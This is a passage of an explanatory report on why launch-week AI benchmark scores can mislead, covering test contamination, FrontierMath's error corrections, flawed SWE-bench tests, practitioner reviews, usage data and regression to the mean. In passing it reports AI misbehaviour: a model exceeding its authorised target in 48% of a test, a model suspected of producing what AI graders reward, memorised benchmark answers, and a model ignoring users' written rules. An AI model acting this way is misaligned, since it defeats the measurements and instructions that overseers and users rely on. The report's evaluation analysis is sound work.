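To look for memorisation directly, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest drop although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The researchers suspected that its training, which rewarded correct steps in a solution, had passed on information about how to solve GSM8k problems, inflating its score without contamination. The Llemma models had almost no drop even though their public training data contained a few GSM8k problems, so contamination doesn't always inflate a score.

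Even the affected models could still reason. Phi-2 solved 50.4% of the new problems in GSM1k, close to the 54.4% solved by Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. On the public test, GSM8k, Phi-2 was slightly ahead, by 56.6% to 55.2%, so a buyer who relied on that test would have ranked it higher. The differences on both tests are small enough to be due to chance.

### Seen and unseen problems in 2026

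FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred mathematics problems, offered a similar comparison for a newer model. Most of the problems are unpublished, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours to solve. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it, so Epoch AI can compare how OpenAI's models perform on problems the company has seen and on problems it hasn't.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

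| Group | Problems and solutions available to OpenAI | Held out from OpenAI | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems | 10 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems | −30 |

The results point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 5 points to a drop of about 25, so the scores could be greatly inflated or not inflated at all. For Tier 4, a standard exact test shows that a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. OpenAI has the questions, but not the solutions, for the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so only the 20 in Tier 4 were fully hidden from it.

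A private test question may still have a published answer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI had a more basic problem with FrontierMath, which was that many of its questions or answers were wrong. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a corrected version and put the share at 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it changed the original 350 problems as follows:

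| Group | Original | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summed up the effect as higher scores for all models and similar rankings. This is expected if most errors caused the marking software to reject correct answers. If 38% of the problems are impossible to get right, a model that could solve 80% of sound problems scores only about 50%. The models stay in the same order, but a ten-point lead shrinks to about six.

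Some of the increases were very large. In April, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 had given GPT-5.5 Pro 39.6% on Tier 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 22.9%, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, collected later scores from a secondary leaderboard. Three systems have Tier 4 scores on both versions:

| System | Original version | Corrected version |
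|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 35.4% | 72.5% |

GPT-5.5 Pro overtook Google's co-mathematician on the corrected version of the test, but by only one problem. The co-mathematician had also run without the usual limits on computation in the earlier test, so the original comparison wasn't fair.

The corrections don't fully explain these increases. GPT-5.5 Pro's percentages correspond to 19 of 48 private problems on the original version and 32 of 41 on the corrected one, or 13 more correct answers. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so the model must have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had previously missed. Different settings or luck probably contributed too, especially since the first score came from OpenAI. Subtracting the two percentages to measure the launch gap would give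 a 38-point gain in under two months, although the model itself may not have changed.

Smaller corrections had already changed individual scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI fixed the marking of one Tier 4 problem and the wording of another in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both, which were together worth about four percentage points. Epoch AI also found a mistake in a published sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the misprinted version, which suggests that they were working out the answer instead of reciting a stored one.

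The corrected Tier 4 was only briefly useful for comparing leading models. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it in June. By 3 September, as Fortune noted, OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a score that left only one problem unsolved.

### The limits of private tests

Outsiders can't report FrontierMath's errors because they can't examine its questions. According to Digital Applied, early human reviews had found that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting. Epoch AI can't open the benchmark to more reviewers on its own, because OpenAI owns the problems it commissioned. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that sharing them requires OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

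When a developer funds a test and has access to it, the test is private only for other developers. OpenAI could have used its copy to train or select models, and Anthropic could not. The results don't suggest that this gave OpenAI a decisive advantage, since Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected version in June and GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the hidden Tier 4 problems than on those OpenAI could see. But neither result rules out a smaller benefit.

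Testing a closed model also exposes the questions, because the evaluator has to send them through the developer's service. Zhang and colleagues believed developers didn't usually train on such requests, but they kept extra problems in reserve in case GSM1k leaked. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another host for data security. That host failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

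Private tests are often small because experts have to write each question. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model answered six or seven of the ten research-level questions in the second batch of First Proof, a mathematics test. With so few questions, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

Technical faults can also distort scores on tests with few questions. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as failures because the evaluation was urgent. This hardly affected Grok's score because it solved so few problems, but a model that could solve 80% of them would have lost about 13 percentage points.

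Cost limits how many models an evaluator can test. xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation and provided computing credits, though Epoch AI kept the right to publish any result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested only five AI systems, with a budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 per system for all 68 problems.

Their benchmark also offers an alternative to secret questions. It uses mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, and a computer checks each proposed proof, so there is no answer key to leak. Contamination is still possible, because a solution may already exist unnoticed in the literature. The benchmark also couldn't rank four of the five systems against each other, because they solved none of the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%.

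### Deciding how much weight to give a private test

"Private" alone is a poor reason to prefer a test to the launch index, particularly since version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index already gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. A private test deserves more weight on a particular skill if it clearly measures that skill better. These questions help to decide:

- Does it test the skill in dispute? A mathematics test can't overturn a ranking for office work.
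- If the new scores are lower, is there evidence that the questions are equally hard? People's results or those of unaffected models can provide it.
- Is the difference between the models larger than its 95% interval? With 41 problems, a lead of one or two means almost nothing.
- Could any tested developer see the questions or answers? If so, look for separate results on problems it couldn't see.
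- How often has the evaluator sent the same questions to developers' services? Newly written questions or an unused reserve are safer.
- Has someone other than the writers checked the answers, and has the evaluator published the corrections? FrontierMath became more reliable after its errors came to light.
- Did every model run on the same version with comparable settings, and how did the evaluator count failed requests?
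- Does the test include the model's main rivals, with scores far enough from 0% and 100% to separate them?

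## Comparing launch scores with practitioner reports and usage

Testing a model on new questions can confirm that its public score was accurate, but those questions were still written for a test. At work, people give a model vague instructions and messy files, then have to check and maintain what it produces, so they see faults that benchmarks don't measure. But their reports are the least controlled evidence about a model, because each person tries different tasks and nobody decides in advance what would count as success.

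### What users notice that tests don't mark

Users can see how a model performs when it works alone for a long time. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes leaving GPT-6 Astra to build a modified version of Python over a weekend. Ronacher, a programmer who has worked on the Python interpreter, switched it off after 35 hours. Astra had added 75,000 lines of code, which would have cost about $1,200 at API prices, but Ronacher wrote that it had produced "absolutely nothing of value". The code contained unexplained numbers and several commands squeezed onto one line. A benchmark that only checks whether a program runs correctly would not penalise either problem.

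Ronacher conceded that this was a bad way to use the model, but saw the same habits in ordinary programming. In similar earlier experiments, models had usually stopped sooner and left software that a person could understand. Ronacher now has to review Astra's work more closely, and coding scores don't measure that extra work.

Users can also tell whether a model does what they meant. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes a trial in which the research firm SemiAnalysis asked two models to build a data dashboard and gave them an existing one as an example. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the example's homepage. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's Codex, left the homepage out because nobody had explicitly asked for it. But GPT-5.5's figures were much more accurate, while Claude made up many of its numbers. A test that scored only the figures would have missed Claude's advantage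 in including the homepage.

Parrott, in *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, reported on launch day that Astra tended to add unnecessary text and interface elements. A colleague at the media company Every had asked for a game set on a cosy island and got a guided breathing exercise as well. OpenAI had announced "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". One of its tests recorded whether models went beyond the authorised target when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is compatible with Parrott's complaint because a model can stay within the authorised target and still add things the user didn't want.

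Speed can matter more than a small gain in quality. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's engineers adopted it reluctantly because it had no fast mode. For Opus 4.6, they had been willing to pay six times the price for 2.5 times the speed.

Users judge a model together with the software they use it through. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed three bugs in its coding product, Claude Code, that had affected nearly all users at various times since early March. Several SemiAnalysis engineers had already noticed that Opus 4.6 was behaving strangely. Benchmark runs in a different harness might not have been affected by the bugs. The last bug was active from 16 to 20 April, the first days after the release of Opus 4.7, so some early opinions of that model may partly reflect a fault in Claude Code.

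### When to trust a coding benchmark

Kan and colleagues advise readers to look at a benchmark's tasks and marking before relying on its scores. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix a reported problem in a Python project and the fix is checked with hidden tests. Its creators selected 2,294 tasks automatically from about 93,000 past code changes, without any human checks. One task required a 19-word error message that its description never mentioned. Correct solutions fail tests this specific, and incomplete ones pass when the tests check too little.

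OpenAI paid 93 programmers to review SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on this version too, after examining 138 tasks that its o3 model kept failing and finding that more than half still had unfair tests. The unfair tests affect at least 14% of the benchmark, so a score well above 86% may partly reflect memorised answers. OpenAI also found evidence that three leading models had memorised some of the answers.

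Kan and colleagues still think a gain of more than ten points on this benchmark "means something", such as the one Claude Mythos made after others had considered the benchmark saturated. This is reasonable for a gain in the middle of the scale, but near the top a model has to pass the unfair tests to gain more points, so memorisation becomes a more likely explanation.

They also look for missing results. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its April announcement of GPT-5.5 featured a different coding test and put the SWE-bench Pro result, which was lower than Opus 4.7's, at the bottom of the page. The engineers likewise found GPT-5.5 better at some coding tasks but not overall. A missing or hidden result is a useful warning when people who have used the model report the same weakness.

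### The whiplash after Astra's launch

Much of the early excitement about Astra came from people who hadn't used it. In *My honest take on GPT-6 Astra*, Alberto relied on OpenAI's material and early testers' accounts, and wrote that the model's one big problem was that "it's too good". He thought Astra would need a miracle to meet the launch's expectations in the real world.

Duke (2026), in *It's just a model*, described the period after Astra's launch as "whiplash". The launch made Duke, who runs a small software business, wonder briefly whether AI had solved software. A week later, Duke had tried Astra on several real problems and found it very capable. Duke reported that it usually failed because it lacked information or access, and that faster, cheaper models could already do many of the tasks it did well. Duke hadn't made a formal comparison, and disclosed an investment in Anthropic.

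Peter Yang, who writes the newsletter creatoreconomy.so, had planned to use Astra for every task in ChatGPT. After less than a week, Yang decided to use it for games, strategy and one-off jobs, and keep GPT-5.6 Sol for most routine work. Astra often explained how to do a task instead of doing it, and it ignored some of Yang's written rules for producing podcasts.

Yang complained that Astra stopped too early, while Ronacher found that it wouldn't stop. This may be because Ronacher had told Astra to manage its own work and start other agents, while Yang gave it everyday requests. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that Astra may stop when users expect it to continue, and Artificial Analysis had also found that it took unusually few steps on office tasks. A single reliability score would not show whether a model tends to stop too early or run too long.

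Opinion at Every changed less than Duke's or Yang's, probably because the team had tested Astra on their own work before publishing a verdict. On launch day, Parrott recommended Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, and Claude Fable 5.1 for complicated products. Three days later, Kate Lee reported in *A split verdict on Fable vs Astra* that the team was divided after comparing the two models' work side by side.

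The programmer Simon Willison also remained positive. On 4 September, a day after writing about Astra without access to it, Willison asked it to draw pelicans riding bicycles and found the results "much better" than Sol's. Over the next two weeks or so, Willison used it for 3D models, an animated map and running routes. These tasks are similar to the ones that made Astra famous, so they provide little evidence of how it performs on the long programming jobs where it disappointed Ronacher.

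All these changes of mind happened within about a week. Reviews of the same model a month or two later are scarcer, partly because reviewers have moved on. Many of the people best placed to judge Astra were testing its successors by the time a later consensus could form. On 22 September, Willison was already writing about Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, drew complaints similar to those about its predecessor. Willison described opinion as mixed and quoted the programmer Theo Browne, who had asked the model to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later it stopped with a question about which of two obscurely named video files an internal reviewer should use. Ten days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work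 out what the user wanted. To him it also seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. If that impression is right, tests graded by AI models would overrate it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". His admission is stronger evidence than another complaint, because he had a commercial reason not to make it.

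### A model that users rated above its score

Practitioners sometimes think a model is better than its launch scores suggest. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis placed Astra level with Sol on its general index, but many people who tried both thought Astra was clearly better. Willison thought even Sol's best pelican was a collection of abstract shapes. Lenny's Newsletter's *GPT-6 Astra is a banger* reported that Astra completed 3D games, a hardware project and several programming jobs that Sol and Fable had both failed to complete.

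The index and these users could both be right. The newsletter Latent Space collected reactions on launch day and reported that people praised Astra most for operating computers, building games and 3D models, handling long office projects and scientific reasoning. The index at that time didn't test 3D modelling or operating software through its screen interface, so a designer had good reason to trust the users over the index. For Yang's podcast production, the result was closer to a tie, or even a win for Sol.

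Artificial Analysis moved Astra above Sol the next day, which matched the enthusiastic users' opinion. But it didn't add a test of either missing skill, so the new ranking couldn't confirm their reasons.

### Why reviews mislead

Visual demonstrations spread furthest, whether or not they represent ordinary work. Latent Space counted 36 million views of the Astra launch in about nine hours. Duke pointed out that social media favours videos, and that most viewers can't tell how much of a 3D scene comes from the model and how much from the software it uses. Astra's pelican scenes, for example, rely on the 3D program Blender.

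The blog kuber.studio calls such tasks "demo-benchmarks" and says they filled its author's feed within an hour of the launch, including recreating Minecraft from one prompt and drawing the pelican. The tasks never change, so developers can prepare for them. OpenAI included a pelican on a bicycle in its video for developers, and Google built a game around one in November. This shows that both companies know the test, but doesn't prove that they trained for it. The test is also becoming less useful for telling models apart. In November, Willison found the pelicans from Meta's small Muse Ember comparable to those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much.

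Developers also choose who writes the first reviews. Gary Marcus complained that enthusiasts saw Astra early and sceptics didn't, and according to Latent Space, many paying customers were annoyed that influencers got access before them. Latent Space's early review compared Astra to a junior engineer who would cost far more, and described running 20 to 50 agents at once, which few customers do. But early access doesn't guarantee praise. SemiAnalysis tested GPT-5.5 before release and criticised it, and Browne's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra comes from feedback sent to OpenAI before launch.

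Reviewers usually know which model they are judging, so its reputation can influence them. The company Every once avoided this problem by accident, when Astra wrote the first draft of the company's review and Every's Dan Shipper thought Parrott had written it. His mistake is better evidence of the draft's quality than praise from someone who knew Astra wrote it, though this is only one case.

A new model can be at a disadvantage because people write instructions that suit the model they already use, and a replacement may need different ones. Yang removed outdated and conflicting rules from the podcast instructions, but Astra still ignored some of those that remained. Claude Fable followed them, although it comes from a different developer than Sol. Instructions suited to another model therefore probably explain only part of Yang's problem.

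The people who post about a model aren't a random sample of its users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are unhappy, and 20% of the unhappy users post about the model, compared with 2% of the others. There will be 20 negative posts and 18 positive ones, so a reader would think that most users disliked the model. Most users of GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore have been satisfied even though Mowshowitz observed that feedback on it was mostly negative. Specific complaints are still useful because other users can check them.

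### A blind comparison on one's own work

A buyer can avoid many of these biases with a small experiment. The newsletter writer Collin suggests giving an AI system five real tasks from the previous week and scoring each from 0 to 2 on four questions: whether the first draft was usable, whether it halved the time needed, whether reviewing it was quick enough, and whether a colleague could repeat the process. These questions account for the time spent checking, which most benchmarks ignore. But the scorer knows which system did the work, and five tasks are too few to compare two models.

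A stronger version of this test would work as follows:

1. Before the new model comes out, choose tasks from recent work in proportion to how often they occur. Save the files and instructions, and write down what a good result needs.
2. Run the old and new models from the same starting files, with the settings and software that staff would really use. Keep failed runs.
3. Remove the models' names, put each pair of results in random order, and ask someone who didn't run the models to choose the better one or declare a tie.
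4. Record the cost, the waiting time and the minutes of human correction separately, since the judge can't see them in the finished work.
5. Repeat the test a month later with new tasks of the same kinds. The difference between the two results is the buyer's own launch gap.

The number of tasks determines what the experiment can detect. If the two models were equally good, each would win about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The following results would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, counting a surprising win by either model:

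| Comparisons without a tie | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible, even with 5 wins |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 33 |

Even 20 comparisons will miss many real differences. If the new model wins 65% of the time on average, it has only about a 25% chance of winning at least 15. A small company can therefore detect a large improvement, but an inconclusive result doesn't prove that the models are equal. Running the same task several times doesn't solve this, because the results tend to share the same strengths and weaknesses.

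Blinding is also imperfect. A programmer who has read Ronacher's examples might recognise Astra's crowded code. And a judge who sees only the finished work won't know if a model asked baffling questions along the way, so the person running the models should record them.

### Usage as a separate yardstick

Usage data measures how much people use a model rather than what they say about it in reviews. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, lists the 50 models that process the most tokens on it each day. It also republishes Artificial Analysis scores, so anyone can compare usage with scores.

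The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), a machine-run analysis dated 2 November, did this for 26 models. OpenRouter listed index scores for 36, and these 26 had appeared in the daily top 50 at least once between 3 October and 1 November. Four of them show how little the two rankings had in common:

| Model | Index score | Rank by tokens, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 5 |
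| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27.8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, low effort | 17.4 | 10 |

The analysis fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's tokens:

log₁₀(tokens) = a + b × index score

It estimated *b* at −0.0065, with a 95% interval from −0.0303 to +0.0173. At that estimate, a model scoring ten points higher processed about 14% fewer tokens, but the interval runs from 50% fewer to 49% more. The Stochastic Parrot correctly reports that it detected no relationship, but its headline claim that scores and traffic "share no slope" goes too far, because data from 26 models can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

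Price explains some of the uncertainty. When the analysis accounted for price, the estimate changed sign, and a ten-point advantage was associated with about 25% more tokens. The interval was even wider, from 54% fewer to 3.4 times as many. A tenfold higher price was associated with about 70% fewer tokens, though that result could also be due to chance.

Several features of the method could hide a real relationship. The analysis included only models that were already popular, so it left out any that developers had rejected as too weak. It also counted a model as having no traffic on days when it fell outside the top 50, though there was still no clear slope among the 11 models that were in the top 50 every day. The scores aren't fully comparable either, because Opus 5.5's comes from maximum effort and Kimi K3's from low effort. If the token totals include every effort setting, the index scores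 don't describe the models as people used them.

Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work a model does. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol in Codex. A company that moved all its programming from Sol to Astra would appear to use AI much less, even if it completed the same jobs. Token counts also include failed work. Ronacher's unsuccessful weekend used about a billion tokens, which would have looked like strong demand if they had gone through OpenRouter.

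Ronacher's run and much of Willison's work would not appear in OpenRouter's figures, because both used Astra through ChatGPT subscriptions. Companies can also bypass OpenRouter by buying models directly from developers or through cloud services such as Amazon's. People often use whichever model their employer provides or their software selects by default, and changing an established system takes time. A cheap model that sorts millions of emails can process far more tokens than an expensive one that a few scientists depend on, even if its only advantage is a lower price for sorting emails.

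A buyer can learn more about quality from usage when people can choose freely between two models at a similar cost. At SemiAnalysis, nearly all the engineers had used only Claude for programming until GPT-5.5 came out, after which most of them switched between Claude and Codex depending on the task. Yang had access to both Astra and Sol and went back to Sol for routine work. A company could measure its staff's preferences by recording, for each kind of task, how many still choose a new model a month after first trying it.

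## Measuring the gap across many launches

Llama 4 Maverick fell after its launch and GPT-6 Astra rose, but two cases can't show which direction is more common or how large a typical gap is. Finding out requires measuring many launches in the same way and choosing the dates, rivals and scale carefully, because a poor choice can produce a gap where none exists.

### Rules to fix in advance

An analyst should decide which launches to include before looking at how they turned out. One workable rule is to include every model that entered the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index in its release week. This rule captures launches that nobody remembers as a triumph or a failure. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers six models that scored above 50 in July: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3. An analyst working from memory would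 probably include Sol and Kimi K3 and forget Terra.

The launch-week score should come from an outside evaluator, in a copy dated that week. Developers' own comparisons often mix scores from different set-ups. *The novelty exposed* (2026) audited 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight developers had rerun the rival models under one set-up, and 22 had taken at least some scores from other reports. Outside evaluators are more consistent, but they revise their pages, so for Astra the analyst would need OODA Loop's copy of the original assessment.

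The analyst also has to record the version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists twelve versions used between April 2025 and October 2026. Willison quoted the company's score for DeepSeek R1 0528 as 68 on 10 July 2025 and as 59 on 6 August. Artificial Analysis had replaced version 2.0 of the index between those dates.

The later date can be 30, 90 or 180 days after release, as long as it is the same for every model. After 30 days, few people have finished a long project with the model. After 180 days, there is more evidence, but developers have often replaced the model and evaluators may have stopped testing it. Ninety days is a reasonable compromise, although OpenAI replaced Astra after only about 75. An analyst who picks the date after seeing the results can choose the one with the most striking gap.

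The rivals must be models that were available at both dates, because newer models can lower a model's rank. For example, Gemini 3 Pro entered the index in first place in November 2025, three points above GPT-5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that by January it was third, behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both of those models came out after Gemini 3 Pro, which still beat every model it had beaten at launch, so its launch gap was zero.

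Without this rule, nearly every leading model would seem to decline. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the organization's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Finally, the analyst needs a common scale. Standard deviations preserve the margins that a count of beaten rivals ignores:

z = (model's score − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

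launch gap = later z − launch z

The group consists of the model and its fixed rivals. A z of 1 means the model scores one standard deviation above the group's average, whatever units the index uses.

### One gap in full: Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives launch scores for it and four rivals. All five also appear in a copy of Epoch AI's index from August, about 180 days later:

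| Model | Artificial Analysis, version 4.0, February | Epoch, August |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 155.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 153.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 153.4 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 146.5 |
| *Average* | *52.4* | *152.9* |
| *Standard deviation* | *2.5* | *3.3* |

Gemini beat all four rivals in February and three of them in August, so its gap is 3 − 4 = −1. Its z-score was (57 − 52.4) / 2.5 = 1.84 at launch and (155.1 − 152.9) / 3.3 later, which comes to 0.68 using unrounded values. The gap in standard deviations is therefore about −1.2.

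Gemini's loss of one place means little by itself, because Opus 4.6 was only half a point ahead in August and Epoch's confidence intervals for the two models almost coincide, at roughly 152 to 163. The fall in standard deviations is more meaningful, because Gemini had led by four points in February and was now only roughly level. GLM-5's very low Epoch score increases the standard deviation, but the gap is still −0.9 without GLM-5.

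Gemini's standing held until the tests changed, so time alone doesn't explain its fall. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a copy of version 4.0 dated 7 June, still lists Gemini at 57.2, four points behind the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1, on which Gemini scored 46, ten points behind Opus 4.8. A gap between scores on two different indices therefore reflects differences between their tests as well as any change over time.

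### Twelve launches

The table covers well-known launches, picked by hand without an inclusion rule. Most have enough dated figures for at least a partial comparison, and blank cells show where those figures are missing. Numbers in brackets are versions of the Artificial Analysis index, and AA-Briefcase is that company's private test of office projects.

| Model and release | Launch-week index | Later index | Arena | Private or other separate test | Practitioners |
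|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 49 (2.0) | 50 (2.0) | 2nd for the promoted version, 32nd for the released one | | Mixed |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 73, first (2.0) | Epoch 147.1 | | | |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | | Epoch 150.0 | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | First, 3 points above GPT-5.1 (3.0) | 48, third (4.0); Epoch 153.4 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 53 (4.0), two weeks after release | Epoch 155.6 | | | Some preferred it to its successor for its speed |
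| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 57, first (4.0) | 46 (4.1); Epoch 155.1 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | | 51.5 (4.0); 44 (4.1); Epoch 149.7 | | | |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 64.9, first (4.0) | 62 (4.1.1); Epoch 161.0 | | First on AA-Briefcase in July | Complaints, some of which Opus 5 addressed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 59, second (4.1) | 61 (4.1.1) | | Third on AA-Briefcase in July | Some kept it for routine work after Astra |
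| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 57, third (4.1) | | | Second on AA-Briefcase in July | |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 61, first (4.1) | 63 (4.1.1) | | First on AA-Briefcase at launch | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 61 (4.1.1) | 57 (5.0.1) | | First on an issue-finding test in November | Divided |

The launch scores for the summer's Claude models come from Artificial Analysis's announcement of Fable 5 (2026) and its article *Opus 5* (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the complaints about Fable. Gemini 4 Carbon is too recent for a 90-day comparison.

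Eight of the models have scores at both dates for at least one rival:

| Model | Rivals in the group | Beaten at launch | Beaten later | Gap | Gap in standard deviations | Later yardstick | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | Epoch | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | | Epoch | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.3 | Epoch | 6 |
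| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1.2 | Epoch | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | −0.3 | Epoch | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Artificial Analysis 4.1.1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Artificial Analysis 4.1.1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | | Artificial Analysis 5.0.1 | 2 |

One model rose in rank among its rivals, two fell and five stayed the same. Grok 4 fell half a place because it led o3 by three points at launch but tied with it at 147.1 in Epoch's later scores.

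Astra is compared with only one rival, Claude Fable 5.1, but the reversal was large. Astra was five points behind at launch. It now leads by 57 to 50, according to Artificial Analysis' page on Astra and the company's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Astra also led in a test from another source, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models. Astra found 77.4% of the issues in that test, compared with 51.9% for Fable 5.1. The percentages imply that there were about 717 issues, so chance can't explain a lead of that size.

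### What eight comparisons can show

The method partly explains why so few models rose. Six of the eight models beat every rival in their group at launch, so they could only stay or fall. Only Sol and Astra had room to rise, and one of them did. A fairer sample would include many models that launched in the middle of the ranking.

Even if these were eight random launches, the true share of models that fall could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. An analyst would need about 70 launches to estimate a share near 25% to within ten percentage points. The eight comparisons also overlap. Five rely on the same copy of Epoch's index, and Fable 5 is a rival to two other models, so an error in one score could affect several results.

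A model's classification also depends on which later assessment is used. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, ranked 1,064 entries across many benchmarks on 23 April. Claude Opus 4.6 was 31st, one place behind GPT-5.2, although Opus 4.6 scores higher on both Artificial Analysis' index and Epoch's. Using this ranking would move Opus 4.6 from "stayed" to "fell".

This sample is too small to establish a typical gap, but it shows that later assessments can be either higher or lower than launch-week scores. Comparing raw scores can also be badly misleading. Fable 5's score fell from 64.9 to 60 in its first week because Artificial Analysis changed the index, yet the model still scored higher than all nine of its rivals on Epoch's index in August.

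### Regression to the mean

A model that ranks first on a noisy test is usually both good and lucky. The luck is unlikely to repeat, so its score on another test tends to be closer to the average. This regression to the mean occurs even if the developer did nothing to inflate the first score.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect without waiting for a later test. They split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The models hadn't changed and the tasks came from the same source, so luck alone can produce an error like this.

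Scores on half a test are noisier than scores on the whole test, so the effect on a full benchmark is usually smaller. Xu and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks, ranking the models again, and checking how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the whole test. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the leader's score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where two systems tied for first at 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this inflation, because the luck comes from which tasks are in the test.

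Regression also occurs between two precise tests if they measure different skills. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of *r*, the expected result is:

expected later z = r × launch z

Epoch found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. At that correlation, a model that scores two standard deviations above average at launch should later score about 1.5 above it, a gap of −0.5 standard deviations even without contamination or tuning.

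Four models that beat every rival in their group at launch also have a later z from Epoch's index, and they fit this pattern:

| Model | Launch z | Later z |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.84 | 0.68 |
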